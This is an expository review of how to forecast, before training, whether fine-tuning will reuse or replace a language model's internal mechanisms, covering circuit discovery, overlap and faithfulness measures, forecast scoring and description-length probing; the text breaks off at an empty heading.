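# Predicting before training whether fine-tuning will reuse or replace a model's mechanisms

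## What does it mean to reuse or replace a mechanism?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In fine-tuning, they train the base model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, for instance to make it answer like an assistant or to stop it producing dangerous instructions. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output.

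Fine-tuning usually changes what a model does, but its effect on the model's internals is much less obvious. It may strengthen mechanisms that pretraining already built, or it may build new ones, and the resulting behavior can look the same either way. Researchers usually find out which happened by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. It is harder to say whether anyone could have predicted the result beforehand. A mechanistic forecast is a prediction of this kind, fixed before the fine-tuning run starts.

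The fine-tuning method alone does not determine whether a model reuses or replaces a mechanism. Full fine-tuning retrains every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose product the model adds to the frozen weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. The mechanism can still change when the pretrained weights are frozen, because a small matrix in the right place can redirect a large computation.

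### The parts that fine-tuning could reuse

Most current language models are transformers. An input passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay the same.

Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. A neuron is a single unit of such a network, most often one inside an MLP. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. If h is the running total, then layer ℓ computes

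h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the total after the attention step. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can delete one of them, or swap in the value it had on a different input, and see whether the answer changes. Interventions of this sort carry most of the weight in claims about mechanisms.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with it. The structure is often a direction spread over many neurons, since single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that papers call features: individual neurons, directions, the dictionary elements that sparse autoencoders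 extract, and nodes in a circuit. A finding that fine-tuning "kept the features" could therefore refer to any of these.

A mechanism is the internal computation (features, neurons, heads and the connections between them) that a model uses to produce a behaviour. It is usually represented as a circuit, a subgraph of the model whose nodes are components and whose edges carry information between them.

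### Four outcomes for a model that counts

Suppose a small transformer can count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. One attention head picks out every *a*, and a later MLP turns the head's output into a number. A developer then fine-tunes the model to count the letter *b*, on data in which every string happens to contain exactly one more *b* than *a*. This example adapts one from *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which reports experiments on synthetic counting tasks of this kind.

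The base model may already contain a weak *b* counter alongside its strong *a* counter if pretraining included a few *b*-counting problems among very many *a*-counting ones. Fine-tuning then only has to increase the weak counter's influence. Changing the strength of an existing mechanism in this way is reweighting, the simplest form of reuse.

If the base model has no *b* counter, the fine-tuned model can still fit the data simply by counting the *a*'s and adding one. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. The pretrained mechanism computes f(x), and the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small, localised transformation such as "add one". The old counter is still intact, so deleting g brings the *a* count back.

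Fine-tuning might instead keep the head and the MLP but change what feeds into them. The head now acts on the feature for "this letter is a *b*" instead of the one for "this letter is an *a*", and the MLP still turns the head's output into a number. This is rewiring, which changes the circuit's edges but keeps its nodes.

Replacement is the most drastic case. The fine-tuning run builds a *b* counter that the base model lacked, using heads and neurons that had no part in counting, and the answer stops depending on the old counter. If the answer still depends on both counters, the new one is an addition. Showing replacement therefore requires switching off the old mechanism and checking that the model still gives the same answers.

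Large models rarely give such clean cases, but researchers have reported something like most of these outcomes. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives a good example of reweighting. It studies why models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one ("I think the answer is B"). In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, pooled over four types of hint. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The heads seem to predate assistant training, because copying two of the base model's weight matrices for these heads into the assistant model barely changed how often it switched to the hinted answer.

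*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits across fine-tuning checkpoints and found rewiring, with edges changing at two to three times the rate of nodes on three mathematical tasks. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found something closer to replacement, identifying attention heads that belong to the circuit of a model trained to reason but not to the circuit of its baseline. This is evidence that those heads have a new role, but not that the old circuit has become idle.

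The outcomes can be hard to tell apart. If a connection grows from almost nothing to strong, whether an analyst calls it reweighting or a new edge depends on their threshold for drawing edges. Gupta and colleagues' case has some of this ambiguity. When they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between two successive training stages, the effect of a suggested answer moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other stage's level, so much of the change is upstream of the heads that carry the hint.

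A single fine-tuning run can also produce a mixture. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compared how a cybersecurity model and a general assistant of the same architecture classify PowerShell commands. The two models share an early detector and a late integration layer, but different late heads dominate in each, and the security model has additional associations between particular command words and the decision to block.

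*TuCo* (2025) idealises a fine-tuned model as the sum of its pretrained circuits and extra circuits that fine-tuning created. Under this idealisation, one can measure fine-tuning's contribution at each layer without identifying any circuits, by subtracting the pretrained layer's output from the fine-tuned layer's output on the same input. But reweighting and rewiring would also make that difference non-zero, so one cannot distinguish the outcomes from its size alone.

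### Why the test score does not tell them apart

Developers normally test a fine-tuned model on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. In the counting case, those examples also contain one more *b* than *a*, and all four models get full marks. Here is how they would come apart on further tests, assuming that each mechanism works perfectly:

| Outcome | Answer for 3 *a*'s, 4 *b*'s | Answer for 3 *a*'s, 6 *b*'s | Counts *b* with the old *a* head off? | Was a *b* counter in the base model? |
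|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 4 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrapper | 4 | 4 | No | No |
| Rewiring | 4 | 6 | No | No |
| Replacement | 4 | 6 | Yes | No |

A string that breaks the pattern reveals the wrapper but doesn't distinguish between the other three. Telling those apart requires intervening on the fine-tuned model and looking inside the base model.

The first half of this problem is called underspecification, meaning that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that these solutions can compute their answers in fundamentally different ways and therefore generalise differently, so standard testing is not enough to assure safety.

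Even a test that covers every possible input can't show whether two models use the same mechanism. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, describes two systems that add numbers on a clock with p hours and give identical answers with identical confidence. One stores a separate set of p scores for each of the p² pairs of numbers, while the other applies one shared rule to all of them. Only an intervention can distinguish the two, because changing one stored entry affects one pair, while changing the shared rule affects them all. Lžičař counts the independent ways in which each system's predictions can shift. Each set of p scores has p − 1 free directions, since raising all the scores equally doesn't change the probabilities. The lookup table therefore has p²(p − 1) free directions and the shared rule has p − 1, which for p = 5 gives 100 and 4.

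In general, claims about mechanisms depend on which interventions the analyst permits. For the same trained network, Lžičař got a count of 100 when he allowed any change to the weights and 4 when he allowed only shared changes. Readers can therefore check a forecast of "reuse" only if it specifies the components and interventions.

### Score, behaviour and mechanism

A prediction about the result of fine-tuning may be about how well the model will score on the task, how it will behave on inputs unlike the training data, or which mechanism it will use. Success at predicting one of these usually doesn't imply success at predicting another, though it is often presented as if it did.

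A forecast of the score is the least informative about mechanisms. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish eliciting a capability the model already has from teaching one it lacks. They point out that both can start from the same score and raise it, so a forecaster could predict the whole learning curve correctly without knowing which was happening.

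Behaviour on unusual inputs is more informative, but it can also mislead. When Gupta and colleagues tested base and assistant models in chat format, assistant training seemed to make four of six models more prone to follow hints. This is weak evidence that training created the tendency, because most of the base models could hardly answer questions in chat format and so had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of the four. A forecaster who had predicted more hint-following in chat would have been right about the behaviour but could have been wrong about its cause.

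Predicting behaviour from a mechanism is easier than inferring a mechanism from behaviour. If we know that the counting model will learn "count the *a*'s and add one", we can predict that it will answer 4 when there are six *b*'s and three *a*'s. This is a large part of why a mechanistic forecast would be useful.

Whether a model will reuse or replace its old circuit depends on the training recipe: the data, the method, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the duration. In one of Jain and colleagues' counting models, attention moved away from the old letter only when the learning rate was large enough and the data lacked the constant gap between the two counts. In Gupta and colleagues' example with full-sized models, Meta's own assistant and another called Tulu-3 both start from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Yet on matched questions, a hint raised the probability of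 the wrong answer by 0.15 to 0.16 less in Meta's assistant than in Tulu-3. Measuring only the base model would have given the same reading for both.

### Who would use a forecast

A mechanistic forecast is mostly useful to people who must decide or vouch for something that a benchmark does not cover. For example, researchers choosing between datasets or training methods would like to know before training which of them will produce a general solution and which a shortcut. Anyone who only wants to know whether a finished model passes a benchmark can more easily run the benchmark.

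Auditors have to worry about how a model could change after they examine it. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with little data and compute, whereas an absent one has to be taught, which takes more of both. Barez and colleagues warn that if a model keeps being updated after release, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change without affecting the scores, so that the audit describes a model no longer in use.

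Developers who make claims about safety training may have the most at stake. Jain and colleagues caution that if refusal of dangerous requests is only a wrapper, a customer who fine-tunes the model on an unrelated task may remove it by accident. A forecast that reliably distinguished a wrapper from a deeper change would help developers estimate how long the safety training will last.

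## How can a forecast be checked after training?

To check a mechanistic forecast, researchers have to examine the inside of the fine-tuned model and decide whether it still uses the old mechanism. They have no agreed method for this, and studies of different tasks have reached quite different conclusions about what fine-tuning does.

### Finding a circuit

Most methods start from a pair of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt differs just enough to change the right answer, such as "12 − 7 =" in place of "12 + 7 =". In activation patching, the swapping test from the previous section, a researcher runs the clean prompt but gives one component its value from the corrupted run. Path patching overwrites only the signal that passes from one component to another, so it tests an edge instead of a node.

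Patching takes a separate run for every component, which quickly becomes expensive. The models that Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and far more edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a shortcut called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. Each edge gets the score

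| (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ) |,

where e_clean and e_corr are the signals that the edge carries on the two prompts and L is a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇L(eₖ) is the rate at which L changes as the signal changes, and the method averages it over m points on the way from one signal to the other. An edge scores highly if its signal differs between the prompts and the error is sensitive to that signal. The researcher keeps the top few percent of edges and calls them the circuit.

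Next, the researcher checks whether the circuit can do the task alone by replacing all activations outside it with average or corrupted ones. The fraction of the model's performance that remains is the circuit's faithfulness. If the whole model gets 80% of answers right and the circuit alone gets 72%, the faithfulness is 0.9.

### Comparing two circuits

Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the architecture, so each component (head 3 of layer 21, for example) exists both before and after, and one can compare the two circuits part by part. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity (intersection over union), which is the number of nodes or edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If one circuit is much bigger than the other, this number is low even when the bigger circuit contains all of the smaller one. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) therefore also reports the share of the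 smaller circuit that lies inside the larger.

In a functional comparison, the researcher finds a circuit in the base model, keeps only the same parts of the fine-tuned model, and measures how faithfully they reproduce the full fine-tuned model's behavior. A circuit rarely reproduces even its own model's behavior perfectly, so *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), which applies this test across tasks, divides the faithfulness score by that of the target task's own circuit.

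Greater overlap between circuits does not always mean that they function more alike. In *Circuit Compositions*, most pairs of tasks had node similarities of 0.20 to 0.30, while the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a string reached 0.36 to 0.42. Yet these three circuits did worse on other tasks than the remaining circuits did.

### An enhanced circuit or a rewired one?

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms a model already has. They studied entity tracking, in which the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and must then say what one box contains. They used path patching on the base model, Llama-7B, to find a circuit of 72 attention heads that locate the right object, pass its position along and fetch the object at that position. They then ran this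 circuit, unchanged, in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of base circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (full fine-tuning) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

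Random sets of the same number of heads had near-zero accuracy. Prakash and colleagues also copied activations from the arithmetic models into the base model, Llama-7B, on the same prompt. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised the base model's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. The base model could hardly have used those outputs if fine-tuning had rebuilt the mechanism in a new format.

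This is good evidence of reuse, but Goat may also use many new components. When Prakash and colleagues searched for Goat's own circuit from scratch, they found 175 heads. Of the original 72, 54 reappear in the same functional group. That is 75% of the smaller circuit, but a Jaccard similarity of only 0.28. Another five of the object-fetching heads appear in the group that passes positions along, which could mean that their function changed or that the grouping is noisy. The difference in size also partly reflects the researchers' choice to start from 90 candidate heads in Llama and 200 in Goat before pruning. They counted every MLP as part of the circuit, so this comparison could not detect a change in which MLPs the model used.

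Goat's extra heads may not be new, either. When the researchers ran Goat's circuit in the base model, it got 77% right, compared with 66% for both the 72-head circuit and the whole base model. They suspect that some of the heads this circuit leaves out make the right answer less likely. Even so, the extra heads seem to have been useful for the task before fine-tuning.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that edges change two to three times as fast as nodes. They objected that studies like Prakash and colleagues' use tasks the base model already does well, or fine-tune on general data. They chose mathematical tasks that the base model does badly and trained on them directly. Full fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 10% to 64% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 500, and from 19% to 91% on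 least common multiples.

To measure the rates of change, Wang and colleagues counted the nodes and edges that had changed since the previous checkpoint and divided each count by the number in the initial circuit. Most of the new and lost edges were in the middle layers, and the changes shrank as accuracy levelled off. Edges changed faster than nodes under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and in two larger models. They concluded that fine-tuning makes a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing parts.

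They also used the edge changes to choose which layers to give extra trainable parameters. Accuracy on one addition and subtraction task was 82.7% when they chose the five layers whose edges had changed most, compared with 77.5% when they chose five at random. So the changes carry some information about where learning happens. But choosing layers this way requires the circuit from after fine-tuning, so it can't serve as a forecast.

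The choice of task could explain much of the disagreement. Llama-7B could already track entities about two-thirds of the time, and its fine-tuning data was not about boxes, so there was a working circuit to improve and little pressure to replace it. Pythia did poorly on most of the mathematics and was fine-tuned on it directly. If this explanation is right, the base model's score is a crude forecast, with a high score predicting reuse and a low score predicting rewiring.

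However, the two studies differ in too many other ways for us to be sure. Prakash and colleagues compared attention heads and ran circuits across models, while Wang and colleagues counted edges. Counting edges tends to make change look bigger, because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. Wang and colleagues also overstate the contrast when they describe the earlier work as reporting only small additions, since Goat's circuit is more than twice the size of Llama's.

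Some evidence also suggests that an unfamiliar task need not produce a new mechanism. Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, trained GPT-2 on a decision task from neuroscience that ordinary English text does not contain. The fine-tuned model depended on attention heads in later layers, which Lin thinks pretraining had shaped for general language use. A copy trained from scratch on the same task depended on the first layer instead. The study covers only one small model and one task, and Lin describes much of the evidence as qualitative.

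### How much overlap would there be anyway?

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) made both kinds of comparison between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. They used EAP-IG to find the 5% of edges that mattered most in each version of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The base and instruction-tuned circuits shared 64% to 66% of these edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 to 0.49.

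The overlap between circuits before and after fine-tuning is better compared with the overlap between circuits within a single model than with chance. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) used a chance baseline. It found that circuits containing 5% of a model's parameters overlapped by 13% to 18% across tasks, while two random sets of that size would share only about 5%. Within a single model, however, the circuits for low and high anchors shared only 66% to 71% of their edges, so instruction tuning changed the set of edges hardly more than swapping a low number for a high one did. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average similarities of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task in the same model. A before-and-after similarity of 0.48 might therefore appear even if fine-tuning had changed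 nothing.

The functional test gave a more mixed result. With 5% of edges, the circuit found in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of the difference that a low anchor makes to that model's answer scores. The edges chosen in the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. There was no such loss for high anchors, although the circuits overlapped by nearly the same amount. When Owusu and colleagues averaged over circuits of all sizes, transferred circuits scored 0.90 to 0.99, against 0.25 to 0.33 for random edges. Whether the circuit counts as surviving instruction tuning therefore depends on the size of the circuit tested. Large circuits pass more easily, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* describes one that was moderately faithful on several other tasks, probably because of its size.

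Li and Subramani's results cast the most doubt on treating overlap as evidence of reuse. They extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, and even unrelated tasks such as addition and general-knowledge questions overlapped substantially. The circuits that two different methods found for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks that probably do general-purpose work.

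When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead of larger units, the gap grew from 0.7 to 29.4 points, so these circuits were specific to their tasks. But they were also less consistent across examples. In the median case, only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the task's common circuit.

So high node overlap is very weak evidence of reuse. A fine-tuned model could have learned a completely new method and still share most of its nodes with the base model's circuit, because almost every task needs those nodes. The nodes that Wang and colleagues found to be stable may be stable only for this reason. Edge overlap seems less inflated, since *Have Faith in Faithfulness* often found similarities of only 0.05 to 0.15 between tasks. Still, in Wang and colleagues' data, the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its top 100 edges with the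 one for multiplication and division. Functional tests need a similar control. Prakash and colleagues showed that a random set of 72 heads doesn't work in place of the circuit, but a circuit from an unrelated task would have been a stricter comparison.

### Four requirements for a validated forecast

None of these studies used the base model to predict its result before training. A test would have to meet four requirements to validate a method that claims to do this.

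Forecasters must fix both the forecast and the method for judging the outcome before training. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that the criteria for including a component in a circuit are not well defined. A forecaster who can choose the attribution method, circuit size and threshold for "reuse" after training can probably make either forecast appear correct.

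The forecast must also be scored on whether fine-tuning reused or replaced the mechanism, not on the model's accuracy or behaviour. At a minimum, evaluators should run the base model's circuit in the fine-tuned model, switch that circuit off to see whether the model can still do the task, and repeat both tests with circuits from other tasks. Reuse is easier to establish in synthetic models, where researchers already know the mechanism and can prune and probe for it.

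A method must then work on models and tasks that played no part in its development, because patterns of reuse don't carry over reliably even within one model family. According to Li and Subramani, earlier work found that the circuits for two language tasks shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compared the ten most important heads for each of the same tasks and found that they shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. For this purpose, three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B and all tested on the boxes task are closer to one case than to three.

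Finally, the method must beat simple baselines. If nine out of ten fine-tuning runs reuse the old circuit, always predicting "reuse" will be right 90% of the time without using any information about the model. A stronger baseline would be the crude rule suggested above, which uses only the base model's score on the task. A method that needs access to gradients or activations should beat that rule too.

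### Scoring the probabilities

Forecasts are more informative as probabilities than as yes-or-no answers, and there are standard ways to score them. In a hypothetical example, 40% of earlier fine-tuning runs ended in replacement, and two forecasters give the probability of replacement for each of five new runs.

| Run | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replacement | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
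| 2 | Reuse | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Replacement | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Reuse | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Reuse | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen run that ended in replacement had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen run that did not, with ties counting as half. The two replacements and three reuses here make six pairs. Both forecasters rank every pair correctly except the pair of runs 2 and 3, so both score 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

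The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where replacement counts as 1 and reuse as 0, so lower is better. Forecaster A's score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.13, which is better than the base rate's 0.24. Forecaster B ranks the runs just as well as A but scores 0.41, so the base rate is more useful than B to anyone who needs probabilities.

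B's problem is poor calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the runs given a forecast of 80%, about 80% end in replacement. B's forecasts average 85%, but only 40% of the runs ended in replacement. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because forecasting the base rate for every run is perfectly calibrated in this example but doesn't distinguish between runs. Calibration also takes many runs to measure, because a proper check needs a fair number of forecasts at each level of confidence, and checking each one requires a fine-tuning run and a circuit analysis.

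## Do linear probes of the base model show which features fine-tuning will use?

One way to forecast the result of fine-tuning is to check which features the base model already represents. If a feature is easy to read from the base model's activations, fine-tuning should be able to use it with little change to the weights, but it would have to build a feature that is absent. Several groups have tested versions of this idea since 2020, and it predicts the behaviour of trained models fairly well. The tests did not trace circuits, so they are much weaker evidence about mechanisms.

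### Why a probe's accuracy can mislead

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. If h is the list of activations for a word, the probe computes Wh + b, which gives a score for each possible answer, and converts the scores to probabilities. Training the probe changes only W and b, not the model's own weights.

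High accuracy on new examples, the usual measure of a probe's success, does not show that the model had computed the property, because the probe may have computed it instead. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) demonstrated this with small neural network probes on ELMo, an early language model. One probe learned to predict each word's part of speech, and another learned to predict a meaningless tag chosen at random for each word in the vocabulary. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe for random tags was more accurate (96.3% against 93.7%), which it could achieve by memorising each word's tag.

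A probe needs many more examples to memorise labels than to learn a regularity, so a measure that accounts for the number of examples needed can tell the two apart. Voita and Titov use minimum description length (MDL). In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the model's activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If the activations encode the property clearly, the receiver can guess most of the labels and the message is short.

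Online coding is a practical way to estimate this length. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any help. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction is almost free, a coin flip costs one bit and a confident mistake costs several. The total is

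L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. With S blocks, i runs from 1 to S − 1.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that probes for two yes-or-no features both reach 98% accuracy once they have trained on 800 labelled examples.

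| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits for feature A | Bits for feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 100 × 1.00 = 100 | 100 × 1.00 = 100 |
| 101–200 | First 100 | 100 × 0.30 = 30 | 100 × 0.95 = 95 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 200 × 0.15 = 30 | 200 × 0.70 = 140 |
| 401–800 | First 400 | 400 × 0.10 = 40 | 400 × 0.40 = 160 |
| Total | | 200 | 495 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. By final accuracy, the two features are equally well represented, but feature A is more extractable. Feature B takes about two and a half times as many bits because the probe needed hundreds of examples to predict it reliably.

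On ELMo's lowest layer, the parts of speech took 173,000 bits and the random tags took 302,000. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy ranked the random tags above the parts of speech in eight of them, while description length always ranked them correctly. It also separated trained models from untrained ones more clearly. Probes read parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy from a version of ELMo whose upper layers had random weights, compared with 97.8% from the real one, but the code was about 50% longer. (Donoway and colleagues' excess description length is a related quantity.)

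### When two features fit the same data

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used description length to predict which of two features a fine-tuned model will rely on. They started from a puzzle about BERT, another early language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT tends to answer that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the sentences share all their words. This shortcut works for 90% of the training examples with such overlap. Fine-tuning did not make use of a better feature, who did what to whom, even though probes can read it from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

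Lovering and colleagues treat such cases as a competition between two features: a target feature t, which always determines the right label, and a spurious feature s, which usually accompanies it. Most training examples have both features or neither. The rest, called s-only examples, have the spurious feature without the target, so they are evidence against relying on s. Lovering and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a smaller share of s-only examples to learn to use t when the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), the relative extractability of the target, is higher. If feature A in the table above were spurious and B were the target, the ratio would be 200/495, or 0.40, and we would expect the model to rely on A unless the data contained a fair number of s-only examples.

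The first test used a small recurrent network with no pretraining, which classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect (a ratio of 1.26), the network made no errors even if only 0.1% of its training examples were s-only. When the target was that the first and last numbers match (a ratio of about 0.001), it still made errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut. This second target was so hard to learn that encoding 200,000 yes-or-no labels took 398,000 bits, about twice as many as with no probe, because probes trained on the early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes.

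In their main experiments, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. Each of 20 datasets paired a grammatical rule with a superficial cue. In one dataset, acceptable sentences have a verb that agrees with its subject (the rule) and a singular noun just before the verb (the cue). "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" fits both. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the rule but keeps the cue.

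For each dataset, they found the smallest share of s-only examples at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect (an F-score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.99). Models needed fewer of these counterexamples when the target was more extractable relative to the cue. The rank correlation between the two measures, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For some pairs in which the target was the easier feature to extract, the models learned the right rule with no counterexamples. The training data in those cases didn't favour the rule over the cue, so the preference must have come from the model.

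The target's code length alone was a poor predictor, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.48, so a forecaster also has to measure the competing feature. That is easy if the experimenter planted it, but in a real dataset the shortcuts may be unknown.

Calling this a result about probes is also problematic, because Lovering and colleagues measured description length by training all of the pretrained model's weights to detect the feature, rather than freezing them. Each measurement was therefore a set of small fine-tuning runs. They measured MDL(t) in the pretrained models by training them to distinguish examples with both features from s-only examples, which the models also had to learn in the main experiment. So the correlation partly means that a model that learns a distinction quickly in one fine-tuning run also learns it quickly in another. This may be useful for forecasting, but it's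 closer to a pilot fine-tuning run than to a probe of the base model.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for what it writes rather than given a correct answer to imitate. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a separate model scored how positive its text was. GPT-2 received a high reward for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature and for negative text if it did not. Most features were small markers at the start of the prompt, such as a symbol or a rating out of ten.

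The relative extractability of the target ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 across six tasks, and the results went in the same direction as before. In the tasks with the most extractable targets, GPT-2 earned a high reward on s-only prompts without seeing any in training. When relative extractability was 0.65, s-only prompts had to make up 1% of the training data for GPT-2 to earn a high reward on them. The required share was 5% at 0.57 and 50% at 0.19.

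The 50% figure is weak evidence that GPT-2 learned the target. The target in that task was whether the opening of the prompt had an even number of spaces, which the experimenters designed to be practically undetectable. With so many s-only prompts in training, the reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply. Cruz and colleagues think the model may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Negative text is the right response to s-only prompts, so the model would score perfectly on them without using either feature.

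Results were also mixed for prompts that contained the target alone, a kind of prompt that never appeared in training. In most tasks, adding counterexamples to the shortcut did not reliably teach the model to respond to the target alone, so a model can give up a shortcut without adopting the intended feature. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, because those runs had not converged. This is reasonable for studying what successful training produces, but someone making a forecast before training would not know which runs to leave out.

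### Features that are readable but unused

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used linear probes on frozen networks, but these were image classifiers trained from scratch, not fine-tuned language models. The images varied in colour, shape and texture. Before any training, probes could read colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. The trained networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as before training.

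A more extractable feature could win even when it was less reliable. In a simpler network with binary inputs, an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time beat a harder one that matched it 90% of the time. But when the easy feature predicted little, the network learned to compute the harder one, although it was harder to decode from the untrained network with a probe. A low probe reading before training therefore suggests that a feature will lose to an easier competitor if there is one, but training may still be able to build it.

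Training also made features that the network did not need harder for probes to read, though probe accuracy usually stayed above chance. This sometimes happened even to a perfectly predictive feature. For example, when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, shape became harder to read from some layers of AlexNet, a standard image network, than it had been with random weights.

Running another probe after fine-tuning is not enough to check a forecast, because the network may have stopped using the old feature even if the probe can still read it. Researchers need to intervene on the feature and see whether the output changes.

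### New facts built on old ones

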